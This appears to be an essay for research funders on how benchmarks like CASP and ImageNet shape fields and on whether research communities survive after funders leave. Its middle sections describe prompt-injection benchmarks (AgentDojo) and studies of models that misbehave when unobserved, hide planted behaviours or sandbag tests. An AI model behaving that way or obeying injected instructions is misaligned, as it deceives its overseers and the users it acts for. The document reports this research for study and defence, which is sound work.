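A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Reading the chain's sequence is easy, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out which computer methods could predict the shape from the sequence.

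CASP gets its hidden answers almost free, because every two years laboratories tell the organisers about structures they will soon publish. The entrants receive only the sequences. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they judge, compare the predictions with the laboratory results. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, 56 laboratory groups supplied the answers and 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 predictions.

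The main score for a single protein is

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the method places within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position. If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

Chen reports in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that CASP scores mostly stayed between the 30s and the 50s until 2020. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 regularly scored in the 90s. CASP pays no prize money, but the result made AlphaFold famous, and its developers later shared a Nobel prize. Moult told Chen that the contest also exposed popular methods as "duds" that researchers would otherwise have pursued for years.

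CASP deserves only part of the credit for AlphaFold. DeepMind trained the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades and a great deal of money determining. But DeepMind was an outsider to structural biology when it first entered CASP in 2018, and the competition gave it a well-defined problem and a result that specialists couldn't easily dispute.

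The contest itself is cheap to run. NIH grant records list $638,990 for the Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in the 2024 financial year. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or less than $12,000 per competing group. The grant period ended on 31 May 2025, and *Science* reported that summer that CASP was close to shutting down because the NIH had not renewed the funding. This was less than a year after the Nobel prize, so even a major result doesn't guarantee a benchmark's funding.

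The next CASP round went ahead in 2026 anyway, with entries from more than 100 research centres. Scores for single proteins had hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, because most predictions already match the experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* therefore concentrates on problems where current methods fail, such as RNA and the binding of antibodies to their targets. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes.

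Other biologists have copied the format. Bigler, a science writer for the NIH institute that funded CASP, mentions contests on how proteins interact and what they do. D3R, a similar contest on how drugs bind to proteins, is no longer active, and CASP has taken up the subject.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began building in 2007. They hired about 49,000 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and eventually had 14 million images. From 2010 to 2017 they ran a yearly challenge using 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each system could make five guesses about a picture, and was marked wrong if none was correct.

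| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 15.3% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The 2012 winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. They trained a deep neural network on two graphics cards made for computer games, at a time when most vision researchers designed their systems' features by hand. Their error rate was eleven percentage points lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. A lead that large on a test the field had already accepted was very hard to explain away, and within about two years nearly all the leading entries used neural networks.

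Even when a benchmark's answers are hidden, organisers need to enforce limits on how often teams test their systems, because a team with many attempts can pick the version that happens to suit the test. In 2015 a team from the Chinese company Baidu used about 30 accounts to test its system around 200 times in six months, when the rules allowed two tests a week. The organisers barred the team from the challenge for a year.

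By 2017, 29 of the 38 teams in the ImageNet challenge had error rates below 5%, about the rate of a trained person, and the organisers ended the challenge. Computer vision was already decades old when it began, and neural networks were older still, but the challenge moved a large existing community to using them. That is probably a more realistic goal for a benchmark than starting a field from nothing.

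### What studies of benchmarks found

These cases are famous because they worked. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Many quickly approached saturation, where the best methods score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and many others never came into wide use. If one benchmark in ten catches on and each costs $300,000, a funder should expect to spend about $3 million per success. A funder could improve those odds at little expense by asking ten research groups whether they would enter before building anything.

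Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, traced which benchmark datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most tasks, research became more concentrated on fewer datasets, though language research was a partial exception. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Some concentration is necessary because scores are comparable only if people use the same test, but it gives a few institutions a lot of influence over what counts as progress.

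In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that DARPA's style of evaluation pulled AI out of its funding slump by making progress measurable and letting the field absorb new people quickly. In their view, it then narrowed the field. Researchers could gain recognition by raising a score, so they had little reason to explore approaches that would score badly at first, or qualities such as explainability that the score didn't measure. The field eventually concentrated on ever larger neural networks.

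Benchmarks can also break a consensus, which is part of their defence. Neural networks were unfashionable in computer vision in 2011, and without ImageNet, Krizhevsky and his colleagues might have spent years arguing with reviewers. Networks also kept improving as people made them larger, so researchers would have had good reasons to build bigger ones under almost any system of evaluation.

Another worry is that years of competing on one test produce systems that are good only at that test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) checked this by following the original method to collect new test pictures for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures, but the systems that had done better on the old ones generally still did better, so the competition had led to real improvements.

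That defence covers how well a benchmark measures its own task, but Koch and Peterson worry mostly about the work that nobody does because it has no benchmark. This is the more serious problem for alignment. Only some alignment subproblems are easy to score, so a funder who pays for many benchmarks may draw people towards those.

### Safety benchmarks and who builds them

The SafeBench competition is a partial example of this. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran it from March 2024 to February 2025 with support from Schmidt Sciences, and offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

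Six of the eight winning benchmarks are mainly about security or misuse, including hacking, jailbreaks, hidden triggers planted in models and mistakes in laboratory protocols. Only two are directly about alignment. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, and Poser tests methods for catching models that only pretend to be aligned. Both had leaders who already worked on AI safety, including Jan Betley, who had received an honourable mention in the AI Alignment Awards. The university security groups that won prizes were newer to AI safety, but they mostly worked on problems close to security.

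Most of this research would probably have happened without the competition. One winner, JailBreakV, was online within weeks of the competition's launch, so its developers must have started work before then. The prizes may have done more to publicise the benchmarks than to produce them.

AgentDojo, one of the top three, has had the clearest influence on other researchers. Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, built it in 2024. It gives an AI agent office tasks such as paying a bill or booking a trip, and hides an attacker's instructions in an email or web page that the agent has to read. It has 97 tasks and 629 attack tests, and measures the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed.

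Several hundred papers have cited AgentDojo, and other groups have built on it. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported that new attacks raised the success rate against one Claude agent from 11% to 81%. Scores on a fixed list of attacks can therefore make an agent look far safer than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google later used AgentDojo to test CaMeL, a defence that stops untrusted text from changing what the agent does.

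AgentDojo has worked as a benchmark should, with outsiders finding its weak points and researchers proposing defences that others can compare. But companies can't sell agents that obey instructions in strangers' emails, so they have a strong reason to pay for work on this problem. AgentDojo shows that a safety benchmark can bring security researchers together, but it is much weaker evidence that one can do so for a problem that companies ignore.

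Safety benchmarks can also become too easy quickly. Cybench, another of the top three, consists of 40 hacking exercises. In August 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of them. By February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them, though it had 30 tries at each, so the two results aren't quite comparable. Scores on a test like this rise with general capability, so a funder should check whether a proposed benchmark has the same problem before building it.

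The closest precedent for multi-agent safety is a 2023 contest that the Cooperative AI Foundation helped organise, based on DeepMind's Melting Pot tests. Teams trained agents to play simple games with unfamiliar partners. In one game, players shared a resource that would run out if everyone took too much. The final scores came from situations the teams had not seen. More than 100 teams made over 600 submissions, which is good evidence that a contest can attract people to cooperation problems. But the agents were small networks in toy worlds, and many of the teams may have been interested in machine learning rather than safety.

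A benchmark for agents from different companies could use the same five parts. The task might be a simulated marketplace where agents buy and sell for different owners. Everyone would practice with the same set of partner agents, and the final round would use new ones. The score might be how much money buyers lose to collusion, compared with a market of agents that follow the rules. But companies change and withdraw their models, so last year's scores may be impossible to reproduce. Including a few openly available models in every round would give researchers a fixed point of comparison.

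### Behaviour that nobody can observe or judge

Some alignment subproblems concern behaviour that no current model shows, or shows too rarely to study. If no model is capable of pursuing a long-term secret plan, a benchmark can't measure how often models do so, but it can measure abilities that such a plan would need. The Situational Awareness Dataset does this with more than 13,000 questions, some of which require a model to tell whether a text comes from a test or from real use. A high score shows that a model could behave differently in tests, but not that it would.

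The main substitute is a model organism, a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a flaw. Because they know what the flaw is, they can score any method for finding it. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a hidden objective, the four teams had only one model to examine, but a benchmark needs many.

Poser is a benchmark of 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair always behaves well, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. Detection methods must identify the misbehaving model by examining or disturbing both models' internal calculations, using only situations in which the two behave identically. Joshua Clymer and colleagues tested five methods, and the best identified 98% of the misbehaving models.

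A real developer has no flawless version of the same model for comparison, and flawed models will probably make up much less than half of those it tests. Suppose a detector flags 90% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. On a benchmark where half the models are flawed, about 95% of the models it flags are actually flawed. If one model in a hundred is flawed, that figure drops to about 15%. A benchmark should therefore report false alarms separately and include plenty of sound models to measure them.

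Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in early 2026. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret political loyalty, which the model doesn't admit to when asked. An AI investigator tries to find the behaviour using different tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the investigator, which a test of the tools alone would have missed. How hard a behaviour was to find also depended greatly on how the team had planted it.

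The biggest weakness of deliberately training flaws into models for a benchmark is that those flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves clear traces in its internal activity, even on unrelated text. A method could score well by detecting these traces and then fail on a flaw that arose gradually in ordinary training. Benchmark builders can make the flaws harder to find by mixing ordinary data into the special training, but nobody will know how realistic the flaws are until somebody finds a natural example to compare them with.

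Models with deliberately planted flaws can at least show that a method doesn't work. If a method fails on those flaws, there is little reason to trust it on flaws that nobody planted. In late 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported a game in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably.

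When a benchmark involves answers that people can't judge, its organisers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate this way, using questions about short stories. Two AI debaters read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the debate and the passages they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

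This measures whether debate helps someone who lacks information. A person who can't follow a proof has a different problem, since showing them every page wouldn't help. A quotation from a story is also much easier to check than a step in a long argument. Tests in which students judge work that specialists can mark would come closer to the problem of following a proof. Formal proofs could also supply computer-checked answers, though only in mathematics and programming.

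A funder could turn these experiments into a regular contest fairly cheaply. One group would train new flawed models for each round and keep the answers secret until the entries were in, much as laboratories do for CASP. Changing the kind of flaw each round would make it harder to win by spotting traces left by training. CASP's grant was about $640,000 a year, less than the largest award in the 2026 multi-agent call. An alignment contest would cost more than CASP's grant because no laboratories would supply the answers for free, and the group training the models would need funding both during and between rounds.

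## Whether research communities outlast their funding

Persistence is the survival of a research community after the funder that built it has left. The researchers may find other support, or they may return to their earlier work. Few funders promise to pay for a contest like CASP for more than three years at a time, and CASP itself nearly closed when its grant ran out.

### What to count

A few years after its last grant, a funder can measure persistence by counting:

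- researchers who were active when it left and still publish on the problem
- newcomers who publish on the problem for the first time each year
- independent sources of money, and the share that comes from the largest
- meetings, journals and contests that still take place
- permanent jobs in which somebody can work on the problem

Newcomers are easy to forget, but they largely determine how big the community will be in the end. Suppose it keeps a share $s$ of its members each year and gains $E$ newcomers. It then settles at a size of

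$$N^* = \frac{E}{1-s}$$

A research community that keeps 80% of its members each year and gains five new ones stabilizes at 25 people. If the funder's exit cuts the newcomers to two a year, the community will eventually shrink to ten, but slowly, with 22 people left after one year and about 18 after three. The old members are no more likely to leave than before, so a funder who followed only its former grantees would not notice the decline.

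A research community becomes independent when it continues work on the same problem with money from other funders, as molecular biology had by the time the Rockefeller Foundation moved on. It is absorbed when a larger field takes over its methods and the separate community dissolves. It migrates when its researchers continue their work inside companies, where they may publish less of it. It collapses when its members move to other subjects and nobody replaces them. These outcomes can overlap, and some cases, such as cognitive science after Sloan's grants ended, don't fit neatly into any of them.

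Absorption and migration can both be successes. Training from human feedback went through both once companies found a use for it. But companies and larger fields take the parts of a neglected subproblem that are useful to them, which may not include the part the funder cared about.

### Law and economics

Researchers in law and economics use economics to study legal rules, for example to find out whether a factory pollutes less if it has to pay for its pollution. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, began supporting training in the subject in 1974 with $100,000 for a centre at the University of Miami. By the time the foundation closed in 2005, it had spent more than $68 million on the field, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. That averages only about $2.2 million a year over three decades, not adjusted for inflation.

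Most of the money, about $50 million according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*, went to law schools. The foundation endowed centres at Chicago, Harvard, Stanford, Yale and several other leading schools. It also paid for people with graduate degrees in economics to train as lawyers, and for seminars that taught judges some economics.

Olin had asked for his bequest to be used up within a generation, so grantees had plenty of warning. The last gifts included $10 million to Harvard, which both sides expected other donors to match (Harvard Law School, 2003), and $3 million to Stanford. A university that invests $10 million and spends 4% of it a year has $400,000 a year indefinitely.

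Observers disagreed about the health of law and economics three years after the foundation closed. In Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008), Robert Litan of the Kauffman Foundation, another funder, said that the movement had become highly theoretical and lost its momentum and funding. Truth on the Market's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008), a blog post, called the field a mature discipline and listed active centres at nine law schools besides Northwestern's, but asked how other institutions could keep the movement from unravelling.

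The more optimistic view seems to have been right about the institutions. Harvard Law School's Olin Center still uses Olin money to give yearly prizes of $2,000 for student papers. Stanford Law School's page *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* describes seminars, working papers and fellowships. Websites are poor evidence of how much good research is done, but law professors have salaries whether or not a foundation supports them.

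The field's institutions lasted better than its politics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*, which discusses a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, reports that moderate liberals came to dominate the subject as it entered the mainstream. Olin had hoped for free marketeers. A funder of alignment research might not mind if its grantees' politics changed, but it would mind if they moved to other problems, and professors with permanent posts are free to drift towards whatever their colleagues find interesting.

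### Academic geriatrics

The John A. Hartford Foundation paid to create academic specialists in geriatrics (the medical care of older people) who would do research and train other doctors. It began in 1988 with $6.4 million for ten medical schools, according to its *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging and Health* (2012), and by 2012 there were 28 Hartford centres.

By 2005 these centres had trained 163 advanced fellows and supported 222 faculty members. The John A. Hartford Foundation's *Centers of Excellence in Geriatric Medicine and Training* reports that 82% of the faculty went on to careers in academic geriatrics. That is a high rate, but the centres presumably chose people who already wanted such a career. A geriatrician quoted in one of the foundation's reports thought the field would probably not exist without Hartford.

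Around 2012 the Hartford Foundation turned from training faculty to improving care in hospitals and clinics, according to UCSF's *New Directions for the Hartford Foundation*. The change took several years, and Duke's centre grant ran until the end of 2016.

The number of American geriatricians fell from 10,270 in 2000 to just over 7,400 in recent years, while the population aged 65 and over grew by more than 60%, according to KFF Health News' *Who Will Care for Older Adults?*. There are therefore fewer than half as many geriatricians per older person as in 2000. Hartford's exit can't explain the whole decline, because the foundation was still training faculty for more than half of the period. *An 18-year Experience with an Innovative Geriatrics Training Model* (O'Brien, Henricks and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of doctors in geriatrics fellowships fell by 14.3% between 2012 and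 2017. This drop was closer to the time of the exit, but it may just continue the earlier decline.

Geriatrics is probably not disappearing as a profession. *The Landscape of Geriatric Fellow Scholarly Activity Participation* reports that about 253 residents joined a geriatrics fellowship in 2020–21. If that many join every year and each practises for 30 years, the profession will settle at about 7,600 people, close to its present size. But the same paper projects that demand for geriatricians will grow by half between 2018 and 2030.

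Hartford could pay for teachers, but it couldn't make many young doctors want to work in geriatrics. *Implications of Changes to the Federal Funding Landscape for Geriatrics Training Programs* (Rangan, 2025) lists the obstacles a 2008 Institute of Medicine report found: difficult patients, prejudice against old people, too few mentors, and financial disincentives. Hartford's money mainly addressed the shortage of mentors. A badly needed field can still fail to attract recruits if the people who need it don't pay for it, and most neglected alignment problems are in the same situation.

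The federal government also provided funding, but unreliably. Its career awards supported 222 junior faculty members between 1998 and 2006, then stopped (Waters and Brennan, 2019, *An Update on the Return of the Geriatrics Academic Career Awards Program*), though Rangan says they ended in 2015. The awards returned in 2019, but the budget for them and a larger training programme fell from $42 million in 2024 to $28 million in 2025.

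Some of what Hartford wanted has happened without more geriatricians. The podcast GeriPal describes surgeons and oncologists bringing geriatric principles into their own training and research. Hartford had also made grants in social work since 1988. A review published by CSWE (2013), the council that ran one of the programmes, concluded that ageing had become part of the field and reached "self-perpetuating momentum". That may have been too optimistic, since Sugar (2024), in *The Current Status of Academic Gerontology Programs in the US*, found that over 20 years the number of degree programmes on ageing had hardly changed, apart from an increase in undergraduate minors.

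Absorbing geriatrics into other specialties may serve patients fairly well, since most of them see a surgeon or a family doctor anyway. Research may fare worse, because a surgeon who applies geriatric methods may have little time to improve them.

### Nuclear security

The nuclear security field consists largely of think tanks, university groups and campaigners who study how to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation began funding them in the 1980s. Its last main programme gave $130.2 million to 94 organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*.

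In early 2021 MacArthur told grantees that it would leave. An evaluation had found no clear path from the foundation's grants to its long-term goals in the time available. MacArthur gave about three years' notice and roughly $30 million in final grants. The decision surprised grantees, though they praised how the foundation handled it. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, said a deadline of five to ten years was unrealistic because experts had been working since the 1960s on one of the programme's main goals, ending production of weapons-usable material.

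*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated private funding for nuclear security at about $47 million a year, about $15 million of it from MacArthur. MacArthur's own estimate of its share was higher, around 45%. Toma expected a gap of only $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million. Even so, Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

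The MacArthur Foundation paid for an evaluation of its own exit from nuclear work, which few funders do. *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people. Ten core organisations had shared $12.8 million of flexible support, and nearly half of them found some replacement money before it ended. Most worried that they couldn't continue as before. A few grantees also said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Losing newcomers is especially harmful to a shrinking field, though this account of who left first is only the impression of a few people.

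The head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists told Inside Philanthropy that MacArthur's exit was proving disruptive, while John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said his organisation was stable and would adjust. Organisations that relied less on MacArthur were calmer, and some leaders said it had supplied only a modest part of their budgets.

It is hard to tell how much money the field has lost because of MacArthur. Figures copied into a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. Most of that drop came before MacArthur's announcement, and the later years may look low partly because some funders report their grants late.

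In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a new joint fund of up to $10.2 million. The consortium received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the funders had received more than $68 million in promising proposals, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount.

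Four years after MacArthur's announcement, plenty of people still wanted to do the work. Some of those applicants may have been new to the subject, so the number doesn't show how many of MacArthur's grantees stayed. But it makes the worst version of Toma's prediction look wrong so far.

### Biosecurity

The Sloan Foundation spent $44.1 million between 2000 and 2010 on reducing the danger from biological weapons. It funded the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The center has survived the loss of this early funder and a change of university, and is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

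By the Sloan Foundation's own account, American spending on biodefence rose by more than 2,000% over the same ten years, and people in the field credit the programme with laying the groundwork. The anthrax attacks of 2001 surely caused most of that increase, but Sloan had started a year earlier, so some researchers had already thought about the problem when the government suddenly wanted advice. Much of the federal money then went on vaccines and drugs, whereas Sloan had mainly funded public preparedness, police training, and work on how biologists can avoid helping weapon makers.

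Part of the gap closed later. In *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), GiveWell, where Coefficient Giving began, interviewed a Sloan programme director about Sloan's biosecurity work and the organisations that were still active. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* dates the start of its own programme to five years before COVID-19, which was about five years after Sloan stopped. The interview must have saved the new funder some searching, though it can't have led to the programme by itself.

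### What made the difference

| Field | Main funder's money | Jobs | Who else paid | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | Over $68M, 1974–2005 | Endowed centres and law professorships | Universities | Decades | Independence |
| Academic geriatrics | $6.4M at first, later 28 centres | Medical school posts, but few recruits | Federal government, on and off | Gradual change from about 2012 | A small independent field, partly absorbed |
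| Nuclear security | $130.2M in the last main programme | Many depend on grants | A few foundations | About three years | Survival with less money |
| Biosecurity | $44.1M, 2000–2010 | A university centre and government posts | Federal government, later Coefficient Giving | Unclear | Independence from Sloan |

The amount of money spent on a field predicts little about whether it outlasts the funding. MacArthur's last nuclear programme alone cost nearly twice as much as everything Olin spent on law and economics, though inflation narrows the gap, yet MacArthur left its field in a weaker position than Olin did. The clearest difference is that law schools pay professors out of their own income, while most nuclear think tanks have to find another grant.

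Advance notice that funding will end seems to help people plan, but it doesn't provide another funder. MacArthur was considerate in how it withdrew, and its grantees still struggled. Biosecurity did well because the government became interested, which a funder could not have arranged through an exit plan. The four cases differ in at least four ways, so it's unclear how much each difference mattered. Still, a funder choosing between two more years of grants and a few permanent posts should probably fund the posts.

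### The FTX Future Fund

Alignment has already lost several funders. The most sudden loss was the FTX Future Fund, which was funded by a cryptocurrency exchange. It made AI safety grants between February and August 2022, and the exchange collapsed that November. The LessWrong dataset on the field's history identifies $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from the fund and mentions an estimate of about $32 million in total.

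Recipients had no notice, and some had to give money back. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers and creditors. A grantee in that position is worse off than one whose funder stops giving, since it may already have used the grant to hire people.

Redwood Research received one of FTX's largest grants, $6.6 million in July 2022. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $10.7 million the same year and $5.3 million the next, so recorded grants from the two funders fell by about 70% in a year. Redwood survived and went on to do its work on control, but it might not have survived if FTX had been its only large donor.

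Apart from the Future Fund itself, no organisation in the dataset closed because of FTX's collapse. The only other closures are the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and OpenAI's Superalignment team. But the dataset mostly covers well-known organisations, so it would not include a student who lost a $30,000 grant and took an ordinary programming job.

Other funding grew around the same time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $18.1 million in 2022 and $42.3 million in 2023, an increase larger than all the named FTX grants for AI safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month FTX collapsed, and the number of AI safety papers in the dataset rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. The field evidently survived the collapse, but it did so during a boom, so its survival is weak evidence of how it would cope with the same loss in an ordinary year.

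### The Superalignment grants and two closed funds

In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, with awards of $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI disbanded the team five months later, just after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Part of the team's work moved to Anthropic, where Leike continued similar research.

The grantees lost the people who had chosen their projects and would have argued for a second round of funding. Grantees at universities still had their jobs, so most of them probably kept doing research of some kind. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many stayed with alignment. Researchers usually name their funders in their papers, so a student could produce this count in a few weeks.

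The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up its AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until June 2025, when Meridian announced it was closing and the Forum took over. In *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum listed 11 new grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, and reserved the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no sign of new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

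The fund's end will be a weak test of whether most of the 11 grantees' work can outlast its funding, because grantees such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI have other donors. The two multi-agent projects, at the University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI, will be more useful to check in a few years. The episode also shows that a fund can lose its manager while its donors are still operating.

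The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 small grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million annually, until 2024. Its public records show only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million. EA Funds, which ran the fund, closed it in August 2026, but a researcher who depended on it would have been in trouble well before the announcement.

The fund closed in an orderly way. It set aside around $2.8 million for people who had already applied, mostly through the first round at Lightcone Commons, which imported their applications. Another $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had not published any grants by November. Some of the former managers plan to keep making grants elsewhere.

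BlueDot Impact has more than filled the gap in the number of grants, making over 1,200 totaling about $9 million. It made nearly all of them in 2026, too late for anyone who needed a grant in 2025. Much of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient Giving, so a count of a community's independent funding sources should be based on the original donors.

### How long research directions last

For each of 18 research directions, the same dataset records the first and last known events, such as a grant, an important paper or the founding of an organisation. It separately records the last year in which papers on the direction appeared, which often differs from the year of the last known event.

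Reward modelling, the study of networks that predict what people prefer, was absorbed into reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than abandoned. Its last recorded event was in 2017, but papers under the new name kept multiplying and reached 1,777 in 2025. Most of those papers are probably about making models more useful, so the total should not be read as a count of safety research.

Agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically what an ideal agent would do, declined by contrast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to formal mathematics in 2013 and gave up technical research for communications and policy in 2024. The 2024 change is the only recent event in the dataset for this subject. The decline can't be dated from publications, because hardly any papers used the phrase "agent foundations" before 2024, though the subject is much older. But a 2025 estimate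 of three staff for one branch of it suggests that little is left.

Neither case is a clear example of a funder leaving. Companies took over reward modelling because it worked. Agent foundations lost its main organisation, and according to the dataset's author, donors also stopped finding it convincing once large neural networks had become the most likely route to powerful AI.

The dataset covers recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. Its search for papers on human feedback also includes newer methods of learning from preferences, and a research direction can change its name, as reward modelling did. The dataset's main weakness here is that it doesn't track individual researchers, so it can't show whether a community survived under a new name or unrelated researchers adopted its methods.

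### What the evidence leaves out

None of the four older fields collapsed. As with Muehlhauser's case studies, this is probably because failed fields leave few records. They have no centre to maintain a website and no foundation eager to describe the result. The true rate of collapse could be much higher than these cases suggest.

Nobody has a proper comparison group. Geriatrics might have shrunk further without Hartford's funding, or the federal government might have trained the same people. Comparing medical schools that had a Hartford centre with similar schools that applied for one and were rejected would help, if the applications still exist.

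In alignment, the growth of the whole field hides the effect of any one funder's exit. The number of safety papers in the dataset grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2025. A subproblem whose papers doubled in that time would look healthy, but its share of the field would have fallen by more than half. A funder should therefore compare an area's growth with that of safety research as a whole. Even then, a falling share may just mean that the rest of the field has attracted more money.

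### What a funder can do before leaving

Funders can plan their exit most easily at the start of a programme. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014 without first setting an exit date, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). MacArthur left earlier than it had planned, and its staff later advised others to have a concrete plan for the end from the start. A funder can also plan to leave without fixing a date. Inside Philanthropy's *How a Major Research Funder Decided to Wrap Up* describes a marine microbiology programme whose funder always expected to stop, but chose when mainly by asking whether it had met its goals.

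Permanent posts are expensive to endow. A professor with a student and some computing might cost $300,000 a year, which requires a $7.5 million endowment at a 4% payout. That is three quarters of the multi-agent call. Paying for only the first five years costs $1.5 million per post, so the same money could start five posts at universities that promise to continue them. Universities will make that promise more readily for a game theorist who also teaches economics than for a specialist in a subject with no students. The funder also has to accept that some of the five professors will later change topic.

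Students need a different kind of protection, because someone who has just begun a five-year doctorate can't finish it on three years' notice. Ten students spread evenly over the five years have about two and a half years left on average. At $80,000 a year each, letting them all finish would cost $2 million. A careful funder would set that money aside when it makes the grants, preferably somewhere its own creditors can't reach.

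The funder should also find out which grantees have no other large donor, and introduce them to one while its money still makes them look like a safe choice. Olsiewski's interview and the Long-Term Future Fund's transfer of live applications to Lightcone Commons are both good models. A departing funder knows which rejected proposals were nearly good enough and which researchers deliver what they promise, and it can usually pass on at least some of this with the applicants' permission.

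A funder should decide separately whether to keep supporting shared data and contests, because everybody uses them and nobody in particular has to pay for them. Three more years of a contest the size of CASP would cost about $1.9 million. If the funder can't afford that, it can at least publish the data, code and past results.

Finally, the funder can make its exit easier to study than earlier ones. Before leaving, it should write down who works on the problem, who pays them and which applicants it turned down. It could then pay someone outside the field perhaps $50,000 to find out what these people are doing three and six years later, and to count how many others have started working on the problem.
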